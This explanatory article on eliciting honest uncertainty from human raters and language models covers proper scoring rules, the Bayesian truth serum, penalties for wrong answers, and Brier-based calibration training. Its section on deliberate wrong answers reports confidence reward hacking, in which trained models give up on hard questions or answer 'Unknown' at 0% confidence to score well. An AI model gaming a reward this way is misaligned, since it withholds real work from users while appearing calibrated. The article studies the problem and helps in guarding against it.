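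These tests used words without context, but context can change how models interpret them. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it accompanies a statement the model treats as true, and that this effect was substantially larger in models than in people. When a model judges how confident another model sounds, its rating may therefore partly reflect whether it agrees with the answer.

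### Ratings of internal states

Some developers ask models for numbers about themselves, such as how positive they feel, as part of welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) examines whether such ratings measure anything that existed before anyone asked. The study used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 conversations per model. After each of ten turns, the researchers asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued.

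They compared the ratings with probes, which measure how far a model's internal activity points in a particular direction. To find the direction for happiness, they told a model to act happy or sad and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases, with some rescaling. They then checked the probes by steering, or adding the direction to the model's activity while it writes. Another model could usually identify which of two replies they had steered towards happiness, or towards one of the other states.

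Going from negative to positive steering also raised the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state, and the effect was clear in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. This suggests that the ratings depend partly on the activity that the probes measure. The evidence that they depend on the probes' particular directions is weaker. In the two models where the researchers also tried 20 random directions, only four of eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

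The rating question itself changed the model's activity, moving the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the score just as far, so the change doesn't depend on mentioning feelings. The ratings had little relation to the probe score before the question and a stronger one afterwards. Where there was a clear positive relation, the earlier score explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings and the later score explained 13.6%. Even 13.6% may be too high, because the model is about to write its rating at that point and the probe may partly pick up the number.

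The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Models' ratings of themselves were almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to those of "the assistant". Larger models did no better on the main tests, though none had more than 27 billion parameters. The study also tried only one wording per state.

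Martorell and Bianchi therefore advise against using a self-rating as a measure of an internal state unless someone has shown that it tracks the state the model was in before the question. They accept that the probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses and not a state behind it, but argue that a rating that doesn't even match the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure either way.

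Asking a model how confident it is in an answer may also change what happens inside the model, but if the answer can be checked, a developer can measure the calibration and discrimination of the stated confidence. If both are good, the number is useful whatever produced it. Researchers can't look up how happy a model was, so they can only compare its happiness rating with another uncertain measure, such as a probe.

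Confidence in a borderline label lies between these cases. For the driving-test reply, a team can check a model judge's forecast of the raters' votes against the actual votes. But if the team only asks how sure the judge is of its own label, it can't use those votes to tell whether "60%" was an accurate report.

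## Rewarding accurate reports of uncertainty

Raters who understand the question, have a good scale and know how uncertain they are may still misreport their uncertainty if doing so benefits them. For example, raters who could lose work for disagreeing with the majority have a reason to hide a minority opinion. Similarly, developers who reward a model only for right answers give it little incentive to report uncertainty.

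### Scores that favour honest probabilities

Suppose a rater states the probability q that most of a panel will call the reply toxic. Let a be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The Brier score is the squared error, (q − a)², so lower is better. A rater who believes that the probability is p expects a score of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term depends only on p, so the rater can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when the rater reports p and positive otherwise. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected loss, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

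The logarithmic score has the same property. Its loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The table shows expected losses when the true probability is 70%, with the absolute error |q − a| for comparison.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

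Absolute error rewards a rater who is 70% confident for reporting 100%. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules, so they don't reward this exaggeration. They differ mainly in how they treat certainty. A false statement made with 100% confidence receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, where a single such error makes the rater's average penalty infinite.

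The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, only rater B's confidence did this. B has by far the best (lowest) Brier score, at 0.015 compared with 0.24 for A and 0.28 for C, although A had the best expected calibration error (ECE).

### When people learn how the payment works

When people are paid according to their Brier score, someone who dislikes risk can report a probability nearer 50% than they believe, to make the payment more predictable. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this by paying a fixed prize if the prediction error is smaller than a random number. A smaller expected error then gives a better chance of the same prize, so attitudes to risk should not affect what people report.

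Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report the chance that the urn was red. The honest answer was the number on the screen. The prize was $8. With a true chance of 80%, the options included these:

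| Report | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The researchers used the same payment rule for everyone and told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. They varied only what else people knew about the rule. Each row below comes from 59 or 60 students who each gave ten reports.

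| What students knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50% when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the rule without the numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

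Explaining the incentives in full nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Another 60 students were not given the numbers at the start, but after each round they saw the chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The payoffs suggest why people misreport their beliefs. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning the prize by one percentage point but raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue. Some students wrote that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for any belief, most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance, so the problem isn't just confusion about stating probabilities.

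The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Without the numbers, women rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 points lower than equally successful men did. With them, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. Moving reports towards 50% would also distort a study of overconfidence, by making overconfident people look better calibrated.

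The usual argument for incentives is that they make people think harder, but copying a number from a screen takes no thought. The students also made guesses that required calculation, after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When they had full information about the incentives, 33% of these guesses were more than 15 points off, compared with 25% to 28% in most other conditions, so knowing the incentives did not help there either. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed the original data rather than testing new people.

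Everyone in the main experiment was eligible for the prize, so these results don't show whether payment improves reports. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper rules, and improper rules produced better reports than no payment. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog post about an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that complex payment rules do not always give better data than simply asking.

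One alternative is to describe the rule without the numbers, though Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work best when people don't understand them. They also suggest asking for less detail and simplifying the payment. People could name the most likely outcome and win if they are right, or say only whether the probability is above a cut-off that matters. For example, a moderation team with a 30% cut-off could let a rater choose between winning a prize if the panel calls the reply toxic and taking a 30% chance of the same prize. This choice is easy to understand, but like any forced choice, it loses detail.

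### Paying for labels that nobody can check

These rules need an outcome, but nobody can check whether a rater honestly finds the reply toxic. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, even if most people didn't give them.

Each rater gives a label and predicts what share of raters will give each label. If x̄ is the actual share for a label and ȳ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, everyone who chose that label earns

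$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}}{\bar{y}}$$

Raters also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose all raters initially think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of people find jokes like this toxic. A rater who finds the joke toxic takes this reaction as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, they raise its probability from 50% to 80% and predict a share of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. A rater who finds the joke harmless lowers that probability to 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone is honest, the labels earn the following scores.

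| Label | If 40% find it toxic | If 10% find it toxic | Expected by someone who finds it toxic | Expected by someone who finds it harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | +0.42 | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| "Not toxic" | −0.20 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Both kinds of rater expect to do better by telling the truth. This holds even for the rater who finds the joke toxic and expects to be in the minority, because that rater also expects the minority to be larger than others predict.

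The method assumes many raters who start with the same beliefs and use Bayes' rule to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. It also assumes that the other raters are honest. If everyone swapped the two labels in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would be the same, so honesty is not the only stable outcome. A misreading that all the raters share would also not show up in the scores.

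*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise these, and people whose pay depended on their score made fewer such claims. This is good evidence that the method can reduce bluffing when the claims are plainly false. It is less certain that the method would improve toxicity labels, because raters may not have a settled opinion to report.

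### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Guessing would have been sensible on most tests, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

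Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They argue that this is why models keep giving confident answers when they are uncertain, even after training meant to reduce false statements.

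Their remedy is a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering beats abstaining when

$$p-k(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the benchmark should set k = t/(1 − t).

| Chosen confidence | Penalty for an error | Expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
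| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question. An auditor could then raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more and makes fewer errors. They call this behavioural calibration. One advantage is that the model never has to state a number. However, they argue from incentives and do not test whether such grading would change models' behaviour.

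Training experiments suggest that similar rewards can work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed reward or penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold for answering. A developer who wanted a cautious medical assistant and a bolder quiz partner would have to train two models, unless a single model learned to follow a stated confidence target.

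### Training with a Brier term

A model that states a probability with each answer lets the user choose the threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

where a is now 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with probability p of being right that honestly reports p can expect p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by finding the likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right.

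The same formula follows from the penalties of Kalai and colleagues. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how to combine penalties for many thresholds into one reward. Suppose that a model stating q counts as answering at every threshold t below q, and that each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t). A right answer then earns

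$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong one loses

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = q^2$$

These are the two possible values of the Brier reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, which covered trivia, science, maths and common sense.

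| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the same instruction to the model trained only for right answers lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.37 to 0.34.

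Calibration was much worse on the other sets (ECE 0.21), though still better than before training. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one could be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions, where the model was often confident in contradictory answers.

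### Giving wrong answers on purpose

A model rewarded on the Brier score alone could easily get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with various rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA. For each reward, the table lists the model's accuracy after training and the expected reward for an honest attempt at a question it has a 30% chance of getting right. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0% earns about zero in every row.

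| Reward | Honest attempt at 30% | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +0.30 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | +0.09 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | −0.12 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | −0.31 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier loss only | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term means that models score better by giving up whenever their chance of being right is below 50%, which explains why accuracy fell most on hard questions. Some of these models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

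A model may not learn the behaviour that a reward mathematically encourages. On one set of maths problems, doubling the Brier term hardly affected accuracy, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the easiest problems in that harder set, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which is safe in theory, still lowered accuracy from 53% to 33%. Developers therefore need to check accuracy at each level of difficulty, even when they use a reward with proven theoretical properties.

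Calibration training can also lower a model's confidence without teaching it which answers are more likely to be wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model on examples of calibrated confidence before any reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Training on the examples and then using reinforcement learning with confidence rewards gave better results on both measures than that reinforcement learning alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

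### Its own uncertainty or the number that scores well?

Under a proper scoring rule, a model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right, however it arrives at that number. In the HotpotQA experiment, a model could learn to report about 20% when both relevant paragraphs are missing and a higher number when they are present. Its reports would be well calibrated on those questions, but anyone who read the paragraphs could make the same estimate. This method would also fail on trivia questions, which come without paragraphs.

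The results of Damani and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained a second model to predict whether the first model was right, using the question and the written solution. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.66, almost as good as the 0.69 for confidence stated by the model trained with the Brier term, so most of the useful information was available to an outside observer. On the other datasets, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the second model. This advantage might reflect the model's knowledge of its own state, or just a more general way of judging difficulty.

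Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for self-knowledge by comparing models. They asked each of 20 models whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks. If models have self-knowledge, one that answered yes should do better on that question than one that answered no. The correlation between confidence and performance was tiny, at 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar overall accuracy. Maths was an exception, but mainly because some models solved the problem before saying whether they could.

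In six of seven comparisons, the average yes-or-no judgement of all the models was also a better predictor of whether a particular model would be right than that model's own repeated judgements. But averaging many models removes noise, and this advantage could hide a small amount of real self-knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It reports that models were more confident about famous subjects whether or not they knew the fact in question, but that among obscure subjects, confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with knowing the fact, which explains about 2% of the variation.

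Neither study focused on models trained with a Brier term, but Moran and Whiting's comparison would be a good start for studying them. Researchers could train two different models with the same reward until they are about equally accurate, then look only at questions that exactly one of them gets right. If each model reports its own chance of being right, the one that is right should usually be more confident. If both report how hard the question is in general, their confidence should be about the same.

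A stronger test would change the information a model has without changing the questions. After calibration training, researchers could make two copies of a model and give each one documents about the same 1,000 obscure people. The first copy's documents would include the birthplaces of 500 of them, and the second copy's would include those of the other 500. Both copies would be equally familiar with every name, so a rule based on fame or wording would give the same confidence in both. A model that reports its own uncertainty should be more confident about the birthplaces included in its documents.

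The researchers could then ask the same questions with a penalty for errors and vary the confidence threshold for answering. If a model states 60% confidence but still answers when the threshold is 75%, it has learned to state a number that it doesn't use when deciding whether to answer.
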